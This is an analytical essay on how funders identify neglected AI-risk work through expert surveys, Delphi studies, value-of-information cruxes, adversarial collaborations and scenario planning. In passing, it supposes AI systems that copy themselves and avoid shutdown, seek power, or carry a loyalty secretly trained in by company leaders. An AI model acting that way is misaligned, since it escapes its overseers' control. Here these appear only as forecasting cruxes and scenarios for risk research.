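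Open Philanthropy commissioned a survey of this kind in 2022 because it was unclear what work on AI governance should aim for. In October and November of that year, Rethink Priorities sent it to 229 people who knew about AI governance from a "longtermist" perspective, which gives great weight to future generations. The survey received 107 responses.

Survey respondents said how they would feel about money going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe but broader than a single project. An example from global health would be developing a cheaper malaria vaccine. Respondents could also suggest other goals and estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe. They also gave their "theory of victory", a plan for how humanity could get through the arrival of transformative AI with lasting good results.

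Even a summary of the results is available only on request, so it is hard to compare them publicly with later surveys. The results also predate ChatGPT, and a team member later acknowledged that the list of goals might have some odd omissions as a result. Two training programmes still put the report on their reading lists, which suggests it was useful as an overview of the options, whether or not the ratings were right.

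Critics object that asking people which goals they like is the wrong way to find good ones. They would start from the outcome to be avoided, work out what would have to happen to prevent it, and look for the obstacles. Suppose the outcome is a small group using AI to seize power, which could happen if a company's leaders secretly trained a model to be loyal to them. To prevent this, someone outside the leadership would have to be able to detect that loyalty. If nobody can, developing a test for it becomes an intermediate goal. A poll would include that goal only if its designers or a respondent had already thought of it.

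This criticism is largely right about discovering new goals. A poll mostly collects conclusions people have already reached, and a goal that 107 people rate highly could still depend on an assumption none of them has checked. But people who reasoned backwards in the years before the survey usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already share their conclusions. A poll can at least show where people disagree. It can also show funders and researchers that others support a goal, which may make them more willing to work on it.

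The two methods work better together. Because Rethink Priorities asked for a theory of victory as well as opinions on goals, an analyst could check whether each person's preferred goals follow from their plan. If someone's plan depends on an international treaty but they support only technical research, the analyst could ask about the missing step. The analyst could then present the strongest arguments in a second round, as in a Delphi study, to see whether anyone changes their mind.

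### Severe doesn't mean neglected

The risks at the top of a severity ranking aren't necessarily neglected. Saeri and colleagues asked how much harm each risk would cause, but not how much money or work was going into preventing it. They also acknowledge that they didn't ask how tractable each risk was. Their ratings therefore cover only importance, one of the three factors in the ITN framework.

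The business-as-usual scenario makes the ratings especially hard to interpret as evidence of neglect. It assumes that existing work continues, so experts were estimating the danger that remains despite that work. A risk could rate high because almost nobody works on it, or because many people do and are failing. It could also rate low because a large and expensive effort is succeeding, in which case cutting that effort's budget could be a serious mistake.

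Spending also tends to vary far more than severity ratings do. All 24 risks were rated as having at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the highest figure among the top five was 21.5%, about four times as high. The money spent on two risks can easily differ by a factor of 50. Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and receives $500 million a year, while another has a 10% chance and receives $10 million. If the two catastrophes would be equally bad and doubling either budget would solve the same share of the problem, a dollar does about 25 times as much good on the second risk. The true differences in importance may be larger than the ratings suggest, since the scale can't distinguish a million deaths from extinction. Even so, a funder who knows only the severity ratings is leaving out spending, which could affect the result more.

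Neglect can also change while severity stays the same. Experts gave their final ratings of weapons and cyberattacks in November 2025, ten months before OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence. Cyberattacks may be as serious a threat as before, but the case for another grant to defend hospitals or power companies now depends on what OpenAI's money will cover.

O'Brien and colleagues went further than their data allowed when they called tests for dangerous capabilities "undercapitalized" relative to their importance. They hadn't asked respondents to rate current funding, so the area's high score didn't show that it needed more money, though it may have. Their direct evidence was that five of the 31 people who prioritised such work said the main obstacle was a lack of money for talented staff. They also noted that AI companies, non-profits and government institutes were already doing this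 research, and that Open Philanthropy had given $25 million for tests of AI agents alone.

Their tractability question captured neglect indirectly, because it asked what an additional $10 million would achieve. Someone who thought an area already had all the money it could use should have given it a low score. But the question captures neglect only if raters know roughly what others are spending, and a researcher who knows a topic well may know little about its budget. Organisers could first tell raters the current budget. They could also ask what the next $10 million would buy that nobody else is likely to pay for, then check the answers with the organisations named in them.

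In the Delphi study, experts' views on vulnerability and responsibility are a better clue to neglect than their severity ratings. They thought that AI users and the wider public were the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but that developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators had the most responsibility for addressing them. Those most responsible therefore have a weak incentive to act, which Founders Pledge's guide compared to a factory polluting a river, and the risks are likely to receive too little attention. But this pattern applied to almost every risk, so it is little help in choosing between them.

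### Who is on the panel, and what they work on

Expert rankings also depend on whom the organisers invite and who replies. O'Brien and colleagues mainly recruited researchers whose work they considered typical of each area, then encouraged them to rate only the areas they knew. In effect, they asked many people whether their own field deserved more money. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues interpret this as a sign of many good opportunities, but one would also expect it if researchers believe in their own work. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check which explanation is right.

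Experts who overrate their own field can distort a ranking when some areas have a larger share of outside raters than others. If every area's score rose by the same amount, the order wouldn't change. Suppose two areas both deserve an importance score of 3.5, and people add one point when rating their own area. If only insiders rate the first area, it scores 4.5. If half of the second area's raters are outsiders, it scores 4.0 and wrongly looks less important. Organisers can test for this by recording each person's field and comparing insiders' scores with outsiders'.

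The Delphi study allows a rough version of that check. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, but all 272 could pick, from the full list of 24, up to three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. If experts had picked at random, each risk would have been chosen by at most 12.5% of them on average. These two risks are also in the top five for severity, so their high ratings don't come only from specialists in those fields. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but 20th for severity. Experts outside that field may be overestimating a familiar danger, or they may care about something the severity scale doesn't measure well, and a funder would have to ask them to find out which.

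Each panel also lacked certain kinds of people. Of the Delphi participants who gave their workplace, nine worked at leading AI companies, 12 in government and 102 at universities. Among those who gave their region, 79% were in Europe or North America and only two people were in Africa. Only one of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents worked mainly in government. These panels probably know little about what companies do privately or what civil servants have tried, which a funder needs to know when checking for neglect. The Rethink Priorities survey went to people who already shared the longtermist perspective of the funder that commissioned it.

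Several exercises may also agree because they involve the same people or organisations. Schmidt Sciences worked with RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks to convene experts for *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025). Staff from RAND and Palo Alto Networks later co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*, which also emphasises the security of AI agents. Another co-author, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, had given feedback on the IAPS survey. This overlap is not improper in a small field, but it makes agreement among the three lists weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

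Some of these exercises are mainly meant to build agreement and attract money. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a May 2026 meeting that Singapore organised to encourage public and private investment in AI safety research. Governments may be more willing to fund a topic when experts from many countries support it. But a list that needs such broad support is likely to favour topics that most participants already recognise.

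### When agreement hides a good idea

A neglected risk may be one that only a few people understand, and averaging experts' estimates can hide what those few think. Suppose five of 100 experts have studied a risk closely and think it has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the other 95 put the chance at 2%. The average is 4.9% and the median is 2%. A funder who saw only these two figures couldn't tell that five experts had given a much higher estimate. The five could be wrong, but the funder could find out in a few conversations.

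Saeri and colleagues avoided part of this problem by averaging full probability distributions for severity, so a minority's high estimates still affected the result. For vulnerability and responsibility they reported medians, which a small minority usually can't change. They also published representative comments alongside the ratings. In later rounds, participants could read one another's comments beneath an AI-generated summary. Anyone who read only the summary relied on a language model to include unusual arguments, which are easily lost in a short text.

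Reading the comments did change some minds. One participant first rated schools and universities "minimally vulnerable" to risks from interacting AI systems. After reading others' arguments, the participant considered how tutoring and grading tools could leak student data or repeat each other's errors, and changed the rating to "highly vulnerable". Delphi studies are meant to spread good arguments in this way. However, participants with unusual but correct views may also move towards the group simply because they are outnumbered.

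High agreement can also be partly a result of the scale. Scores can't go above 5, so an average close to 5 is possible only if nearly everyone gives high marks. This may help explain why, in the IAPS survey, four of the five areas with the strongest agreement were among the 15 most promising. The areas with the most disagreement tended to involve building safety mechanisms, and several concerned hardware security. A funder who dropped these because of their lower averages could miss an area where a few specialists know of a practical method unknown to the rest.

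Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration for disagreements that a Delphi study can't resolve. In this approach, people with opposing views work together to find the source of their disagreement and agree on what evidence would settle it. That takes time, so a funder might reserve it for disagreements that affect a large grant. For the rest, the organisers can send the people with the most unusual ratings a few questions about what they have seen that others haven't.

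## How are the questions that would change a decision found?

Experts on AI risk disagree about far more questions than a funder could settle, and many of the answers would make no difference to its grants. The questions worth pursuing are cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change a person's view on a larger question or decision.

An answer that would change a funder's beliefs about the danger from AI won't always change its grants. Many people would change their estimate of that danger if a test showed that models can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. But a funder that would support work on controlling such models whatever the result can make the grant without waiting for the test. A grant may also depend on whether a research group can hire three more engineers, although knowing this wouldn't change anyone's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

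### How informative an answer is

The value of information (VOI) of a question is how much someone can expect its answer to improve a belief or a decision, counting how likely each answer is. Take a forecaster who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. She gives a certain warning sign a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, she will raise her estimate to 30%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 5%. Her numbers are consistent, because her two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, average out to her present one:

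0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

People often break this rule. If she had given the sign a 50% chance of appearing and still put the risk at 30% if it did, that branch alone would imply a risk of 15%. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that its forecasters often made this mistake at first, so the survey software prompted them to revise their answers.

McCaslin's team measures each change of mind with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a present estimate p and a later estimate q, it is:

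D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The VOI is the average of this measure over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is:

0.2 × D(30%, 10%) + 0.8 × D(5%, 10%) = 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017 = 0.044

That figure is hard to interpret by itself, so the team divides it by the most a forecaster could learn, which is the amount they would learn from an oracle that told them whether the catastrophe will happen. For a 10% risk, the maximum is −0.1 × ln(0.1) − 0.9 × ln(0.9) = 0.325, so the warning sign scores 0.044/0.325, or 13.6% of the maximum. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million has much less to learn from the oracle, so the percentage also allows a fairer comparison between worried and unworried people.

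A dramatic event can score low because it is unlikely. If the forecaster gave some other event a one in 1,000 chance but would raise her estimate from 10% to 90% if it happened, that event would score only about 0.5% of the maximum. An event scores zero if it wouldn't change the forecast, however likely it is. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, the research group behind *Conditional Trees*, someone gives a deadly cyberattack a 15% chance but would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% whether or not the attack happened.

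### When an informative answer changes no grant

Suppose the forecaster with the 10% estimate also runs a fund, and has to choose between two projects that cost the same. One reduces AI risk and does one unit of good for each percentage point of risk, so it is worth 10 units at present. The other improves hospital ventilation, and its value doesn't depend on AI. The warning sign is worth this much to her decision:

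| Value of ventilation project | Best choice now | Average value if she learns the answer first | Gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | AI project (10) | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | AI project (10) | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| 15 | Ventilation (15) | 18 | 3 |
| 40 | Ventilation (40) | 40 | 0 |

In the first row, the AI project will be worth either 30 or 5 units, and the alternative is worth only 3. She funds the AI project either way, so the answer doesn't help with this decision, even though it scores 13.6% of the maximum for her beliefs. In the second row, she would switch to ventilation if the sign failed to appear, so she would get 30 units a fifth of the time and 8 units the rest of the time, an average of 12.4. Information is worth most when the options are close in value, so a funder looking for decision cruxes should start with those decisions.

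The answer also has to arrive in time. In the second row, she could wait until 2030 before choosing, but the AI project might be less useful by then. If the ventilation project keeps its full value, waiting is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the AI project's effect by less than 40%.

Large disagreements about risk can also be irrelevant to a decision. One participant in a study of AI forecasters thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. A funder who agreed would gain little from paying researchers to find out which figure is right. The funder would do better to ask which projects work, who else will fund them and whether capable people are available.

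### Asking experts for warning signs

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tried to systematically find cruxes for beliefs. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a certain year and would greatly change that estimate. After choosing the best one, the interviewee repeated the exercise for two later years.

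The result is a conditional tree, a diagram whose branches show how each event would change the chance of the final outcome. Interviewees learned the method in about ten minutes. They could win $1,000 if an idea of theirs led to one of the most valuable questions.

A team of question writers turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions precise enough for anyone to check the answers later. For example, one expert imagined AI systems shutting many people out of an important part of life, such as by blacklisting them, and the response being inadequate. The writers specified five ways this could happen by 2030, including AI systems keeping at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

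Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, giving rough estimates that the team used to choose a shorter list for careful study. They later spent about 20 minutes on each of the shortlisted questions. Eleven experts also took part, but each of them answered only three or six questions. For comparison, the superforecasters rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. These are some of the scores, as percentages of the maximum VOI:

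| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't reduce the danger | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of voting, travel, banking or similar activities | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2050, developers have to disable a costly AI system that seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
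| By 2030, experts agree that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will be cheap to make | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, no highly capable AI system shows good evidence of being aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| By mid-2027, OpenAI announces that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence (platform question) | 0.28% | Not asked |

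The first five rows are the superforecasters' top five, and the last is the best of the platform questions. Among questions whose answers will be known by 2030, interview questions were on average nine times as informative as platform questions (p = .025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison covered only 13 of the 75 interview questions. Nine of those 13 were more informative than every platform question.

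McCaslin's team points out that the platforms weren't trying to maximise VOI. People may forecast whether a language model will win at chess because they enjoy it, and that question scored 0.00%. The interview questions also had an advantage, because several reached the final comparison after the same superforecasters had rated them highly in the first round. Even so, the result suggests that a funder that takes its questions from a popular platform will mostly learn about events that are interesting in themselves.

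The interviews also focused more on alignment and concrete harms from AI, which made up 40% of the topic labels on the interview questions, compared with 19% on the platforms. A member of McCaslin's team checked the experts' 31 ideas about alignment against existing platform questions and judged that only two were already fully or mostly covered. The interviews are therefore a way to find neglected questions, which may lead to neglected work.

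### What eight forecasters can show

Much of the second-highest score comes from one superforecaster. This person gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut people out of ordinary life, but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. Half of this person's extinction estimate therefore depended on an event that the others thought far more likely but barely relevant to extinction. The question scored 25% of the maximum for this forecaster. Without that answer, the question's average score would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the ninefold advantage of the 2030 questions would shrink to roughly sixfold.

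McCaslin and colleagues used averages despite such outliers, because one unusual view in a group of eight may represent a real faction among forecasters in general. That is sensible for a search, but the ranking of the questions is unreliable because no difference between individual questions was statistically significant within either group.

The first round may also have discarded better questions than it kept. Experts had little time, so five of the team's colleagues tried to rate the questions as a worried expert would, but they did this badly. One question about AI systems making purchases on their own reached the final survey only because the team picked it at random from the bottom half of the list as a check. The experts rated it second among the questions for 2030.

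The questions that scored highest for the experts tend to resolve too late to guide near-term grants. On average, questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 scored 5.9% of the maximum for them, while those resolving by 2030 scored 0.6%. Knowing in 2070 whether anyone has built an aligned system would be very informative, but a funder has to decide long before then. There is also little evidence that people can forecast accurately over such long periods, or predict how an event would change their minds.

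Small changes in the wording of a warning sign can even reverse its effect on forecasts of risk. On average, experts said that the risk of extinction would be nearly twice as high if AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life. Will Aldred questioned this in a comment on a forum summary of the study, *Conditional Trees* (Tegan, Jhrosenberg and colleagues, 2024). He wrote that a warning might show that AI is more dangerous, but could also persuade governments and companies to act. Avital Morris, one of the researchers, replied that a similar group had expected the risk to fall after warnings that involved mass deaths or great damage.

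The expert's original idea included an inadequate response, which the writers left out of the final question but kept in the question about a million deaths, the one with the highest score. A funder can learn from this to ask separately about a disaster and the response to it. If a disaster would already lead governments to act, a grant to prepare detailed laws in advance might achieve more than one to warn about the risk.

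McCaslin's team says the method's main limitation is the amount of labour it requires. Careful forecasts on all 75 questions would have taken each superforecaster about 25 hours. The quick first round reduced this to five to six hours, but the team still had to conduct the interviews, write the questions and check the answers. It now recommends turning only one or two ideas from each interview into full questions, and suggests that language models or paid crowds could help.

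A funder could reduce the work further by asking about its own decision instead of about extinction. It might ask ten people, "Should we renew this programme in 2028?", and then ask what could plausibly happen before 2028 to change their answers. This would miss some warning signs for the distant future, but every answer would concern a choice the funder faces.

### Trying to settle the argument about AI risk

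*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration with 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and others in effective altruism. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The two groups failed to persuade each other, as experts and superforecasters had in an earlier forecasting contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

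The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and searched for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, which suggests a total of roughly 1,200 hours. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the dispute wasn't simply a misunderstanding.

The two groups barely converged. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate was only partly responsible for the concerned group's change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said the reason was the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

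One of the best short-term cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a model could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. The concerned group would be reassured if several more years of progress produced no such model. Rosenberg's team expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

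To find cruxes of this kind, the team used a second measure, the value of discrimination, which estimates how much an answer will reduce disagreement between two people. An answer can be informative to both without reducing their disagreement, for instance if it makes both equally more worried. An answer can be expected to reduce their disagreement only if they disagree about how likely that answer is.

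Suppose a concerned expert thinks that METR has an 80% chance of finding such a model. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 24% if it does and 4% if it doesn't, for an overall risk of 20%. A sceptic gives the finding a 10% chance, and puts the risk at 5.5% if it occurs and 0.5% if it doesn't, for an overall risk of 1%. They are 19 points apart now, and will be 18.5 points apart if METR finds such a model and 3.5 if it doesn't. The team's formula for a compromise between their two forecasts gives the finding a 40% chance, so the expected gap is 0.4 × 18.5 + 0.6 × 3.5 = 9.5 points, half the current gap.

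If they had agreed on the chance of the finding, the expected gap couldn't have shrunk at all, because each person's present estimate is already the average of the two estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each is. This helps to explain why the real cruxes reduced the expected disagreement so little. The two groups also found mostly different questions most informative. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and harmful behaviour by AI systems. The near-term economic effects of AI, though often debated, didn't seem to be a strong crux for either group.

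### What a funder can do about a dispute that won't close

A funder that waits until 2030 for the experts to agree will probably be disappointed. The final medians of 20% and 0.12% differ by a factor of about 170. That is more than four points on the 80,000 Hours scale, which is enough to settle most rankings, all else equal. Closing a twentieth of the gap might not change the funder's decision.

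But a change that looks small in percentage points can matter to a funder. The gap between a concerned expert and a sceptic narrows by 1.2 points if the expert goes from 20% to 18.8%, or if the sceptic goes from 0.12% to 1.32%. The expert's priorities will hardly change in the first case, but in the second, AI risk becomes 11 times as important in the sceptic's ranking. A funder should therefore ask each side what it would pay for after each possible answer, as well as how its probabilities would change.

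The two groups also disagreed less than their headline estimates suggest. The concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause at least one of several severe outcomes over the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450. Some of the dispute is therefore about timing, which matters a great deal for an emergency research programme but less for institutions that would still be useful in a century.

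The two sides' failure to agree may be evidence about which is right. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, one reader argued that a long argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably weak. Another had suggested that the concerned side needs long arguments because it is predicting a break with the past, while sceptics can point to history. Both points are reasonable. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved within a year or two, and the institute leaves open how much accurate forecasts about AI in 2030 should count as evidence about 2100.

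Adversarial collaborations often persuade their participants only to a limited extent. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in one whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% said someone had, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. That kind of result could be enough to help a funder choose projects. For example, both sides might agree that a safety test works for one type of system and not another, even if they still disagree about the total risk.

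The METR question also suggests that both sides could support grants for independent tests of dangerous capabilities. These would give sceptics the demonstrations they ask for and could reassure the concerned group. However, the tests may not need more money.

### Models that link many cruxes

Cruxes are often related, so a funder can't judge them all separately. Suppose a catastrophe requires that advanced AI arrives by 2040 (50% likely), that its developers fail to align it (40%) and that nobody corrects the failure in time (50%). If the three are independent, the risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%.

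Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance of a race between developers. In a race, the chance of an alignment failure is 60% and the chance that nobody corrects it is 75%. Without a race, the figures are 20% and 25%. The averages are still 40% and 50%, but the total risk rises to 12.5% because the two failures tend to occur together. The risk is 22.5% with a race and 2.5% without one. Someone who asked separate experts about alignment and about correcting failures could miss this link. In this model, a grant that reduced the chance of a race from 50% to 40% would lower the total risk by two percentage points.

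*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to build a much larger model of this kind. The project started from a diagram of major disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, then used a literature review and discussions with experts to map how the main hypotheses about catastrophic AI risk depend on each other. The map connects questions about how AI might develop, how its goals could go wrong and which research might help to a set of possible failures. The project also produced an initial software version that accepts probability estimates, so a user can change an assumption and see how the estimated risks respond.

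Such a map is useful even before anyone adds numbers. If two experts disagree about whether a research programme is worth funding, they can follow the links back to the first assumption they don't share. An assumption that affects many outcomes is a good candidate for further study, and a link that no researcher has examined may be a gap.

Adding numbers is much harder. McCaslin's team asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four events. On average, the seven who replied put the probability of extinction at 10.7 times their current estimate if all four events happened, and 0.3 times if none did. Ten events would have 1,024 combinations. A linked model avoids this because it only requires estimates of how each event depends on its direct causes. If each of the ten had at most two direct causes, 40 probabilities would be enough.

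Even a model with only 40 estimates can suggest more certainty than its builders have. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.25% in the main survey to 0.94% in the later one about combinations, because two people had raised theirs about fourfold. McCaslin's team suggests the two may have reacted to recent events or to the exercise itself. A funder can test a linked model by running it with each side's estimates. If the same grant looks best both times, the funder doesn't need to settle the disagreement. If the choice changes, the funder can alter the estimates one at a time to find which disagreement changes it.

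### Scoring answers that nobody can check yet

Some cruxes won't resolve for decades, and others never will, such as how much a proposed treaty would have reduced the risk if governments had signed it. Organisers can't reward accuracy on these in the usual way. One substitute is reciprocal scoring, in which organisers put skilled forecasters in two separate groups, ask both groups the same question and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. If the groups can't communicate, and each expects the other to reason carefully, the best strategy is often to work out the most defensible answer.

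For example, a funder could ask two groups how much a $20 million programme of security research would lower the risk of someone stealing a powerful model. If one group's median answer is a reduction of 4%, a member of the other group who predicted 5% would earn more than one who predicted 15%, because 5% is closer. The funder gets an answer in weeks, and the payment gives forecasters a reason to take the question seriously.

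But the method rewards agreement with the other group, which may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster knows of a security flaw that few others understand and privately expects a reduction of 15%. If she thinks the other group will say 4%, she earns most by also saying 4%. Discouraging people from reporting what only they have noticed is a serious defect in a search for neglected risks. The score also depends on which group is chosen. A prediction of the chance of an AI catastrophe would have to be close to 20% to score well against the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, but close to 0.12% to score well against the sceptics.

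Organisers can reduce the problem by asking each person for their own estimate and their prediction of the other group's. McCaslin's team did something similar by asking superforecasters what they believed and, separately, what they thought experts believed. A large difference between the two answers shows where someone knowingly disagrees with the consensus. The funder can then ask why they disagree and what nearer-term event, if any, would show whether their reason is right.

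## How does scenario planning reveal missing interventions?

A funder can use scenario planning to prepare for a catastrophe without knowing how likely it is. Forecasters estimate the chance of an event, whereas scenario planners describe several plausible futures and ask what people would need in each. Their answers can reveal missing interventions, meaning things people would badly need in some future but nobody is preparing now.

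*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that defence planners prepare a response to a particular war even when they disagree about how likely it is. The RAND report advises planners to concentrate on AI scenarios that are plausible, would have large consequences and lack adequate preparation. Language models drafted most of the report, and researchers checked and revised it.

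In *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, Katzke (2024) recommends the method partly because forecasts about AI have been poor. On yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus had a Brier score (the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened) of 0.207. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Katzke thinks scenario planning and forecasting work best together. If a strategy would succeed with slow AI progress but fail with fast progress, the funder knows to ask forecasters how fast AI will progress.

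*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) traces scenario planning to American and French government agencies in the 1950s, while *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) dates it to RAND in the 1960s. The oil company Shell adopted it in the late 1960s, and other companies took notice when Shell coped well with the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it. The method's reputation therefore spread because of one company's success in one crisis, which is weak evidence that it works.

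### Choosing the parameters

Planners start by choosing strategic parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that affect which actions would help, such as the speed of AI progress. A simple exercise may need only one. Anthropic, for example, has considered optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard it will be to make AI safe. The economist Anton Korinek compared three scenarios: "business as usual", artificial general intelligence in about 20 years, and artificial general intelligence in about five.

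Katzke combines these two lists into a grid of nine scenarios. The combinations matter because the effect of one parameter can depend on another. For example, more time before general intelligence arrives usually seems safer, but if alignment turned out to be easy, people might be better off getting the benefits sooner.

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that advises policymakers, started from a much longer list of 25 parameters. They kept the nine that seemed most relevant to decisions and most independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, usually with a threshold. For instance, "Automated AI R&D" means that AI agents could make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast. Precise definitions help people recognise later which future they are in.

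The choice of parameters also limits which gaps an exercise can reveal. The centre's team considered whether at least half of Americans would come to see AI systems as conscious, but left this out of its nine parameters because they expected it to matter mostly through its effect on an international agreement. That is reasonable for a study of AI governance, but a funder looking for neglected work on AI welfare should include it.

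### Reducing millions of combinations to a handful

The number of scenarios is the product of the number of values each parameter can take. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625 combinations. At one minute per combination, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need about 81 years to read them all. Even much smaller sets are hard to handle. Katzke describes a study of EU competition law in which Hua and Belfield used five variables with 486 combinations. They examined the variables separately, so they could have missed effects that appear only when two variables interact.

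Planners can avoid most of this work by checking pairs of values. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and with five values per parameter, each of those has 25 pairs of values, for a total of 1,125. Checking them takes about 19 hours at a minute each. Each pair of values that planners reject as contradictory removes 390,625 complete combinations, or 4% of the original total.

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) used this method to imagine Earth's future and so help astronomers recognise signs of technology elsewhere. The researchers rated the consistency of each pair from 0 to 3 and kept only pairs that scored 2 or 3. A language model supplied arguments, but people made the decisions.

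The Centre for Future Generations chose nine yes-or-no parameters, which have 512 possible combinations. Its team describes four rules for discarding combinations, which on their own would leave 210. One rule excludes an arms race between the United States and China in a world without automated AI research, because the team doubted that governments would treat AI as urgent without rapid gains. Another excludes futures in which anyone can download very powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale, which the team thought plausible but less useful for policymakers to read about. The team then grouped the remaining combinations into ten main narratives, drafted them year by year and revised them after comments from outside experts.

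Rules like these can also discard a neglected risk. For example, two governments could start racing long before either has automated AI research, because each expects the other to do so soon. A funder can guard against this by keeping a list of rejected combinations and asking an outsider to write a believable story for a few of them. If the outsider succeeds, the rule was probably too strict.

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) divides the future of AI into 14 parameters with three or four possible values each, which give 15,116,544 combinations. The researchers used surveys and a clustering algorithm to reduce this set. They collected 79 surveys on how likely each value was and 42 on how much impact it would have. The impact questions required more speculation, which may be why fewer people completed them.

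The team then paired the values and averaged each pair's scores. For example, respondents gave a very fast transition to advanced AI an impact of 88 out of 100 and a likelihood of 45. They gave the arrival of such AI within 20 years an impact of 78 and a likelihood of 42. The pair therefore scores 83 for impact and 43.5 for likelihood. Kilian's team grouped pairs with similar scores using an algorithm called K-means, for which the analyst chooses the number of groups. The study ended with four scenarios.

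This makes the set small enough to read, but an average can't show whether two things are likely to happen together. Respondents gave weak international governance a likelihood of 44 and strong governance 43. Averaging each with the rating for a fast transition gives 44.5 and 44, so the two pairs look about equally likely. But a fast transition might leave governments no time to build strong institutions. Kilian and colleagues also measured correlations between the ratings, but these could partly reflect respondents' general optimism or pessimism. Clustering may also hide an unusual combination in a large group, where a funder looking for neglected risks could miss it.

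### From two parameters to a missing intervention

Suppose a funder wants to know what people would need after a serious AI accident. It chooses two parameters: whether governments halt the largest training runs, and whether the United States and China act together. It then writes a short account of the following year for each combination, lists what people in that account would need, and asks who is working on it. The last column here is invented:

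| Scenario | What people would need | Who is preparing it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt, acting together | Tests to decide when training may resume, and inspectors both countries trust | Nobody |
| Halt, acting separately | A way to tell whether the other country is still training | Three research groups |
| No halt, acting together | Shared safety standards | Several government institutes |
| No halt, acting separately | Protection against model theft, and tests inside companies | Companies and several non-profits |

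The missing intervention is a procedure for ending a halt. Someone who writes a scenario covering the 12 months after a halt begins has to decide what happens when a company asks to resume training, which people who campaign for a halt may not consider. Without agreed conditions for resuming, the halt might collapse under commercial pressure or continue long after the danger has passed. The Centre for Future Generations describes such a collapse in a scenario ending called "Unstable Pause", in which competition leads developers to start scaling up again.

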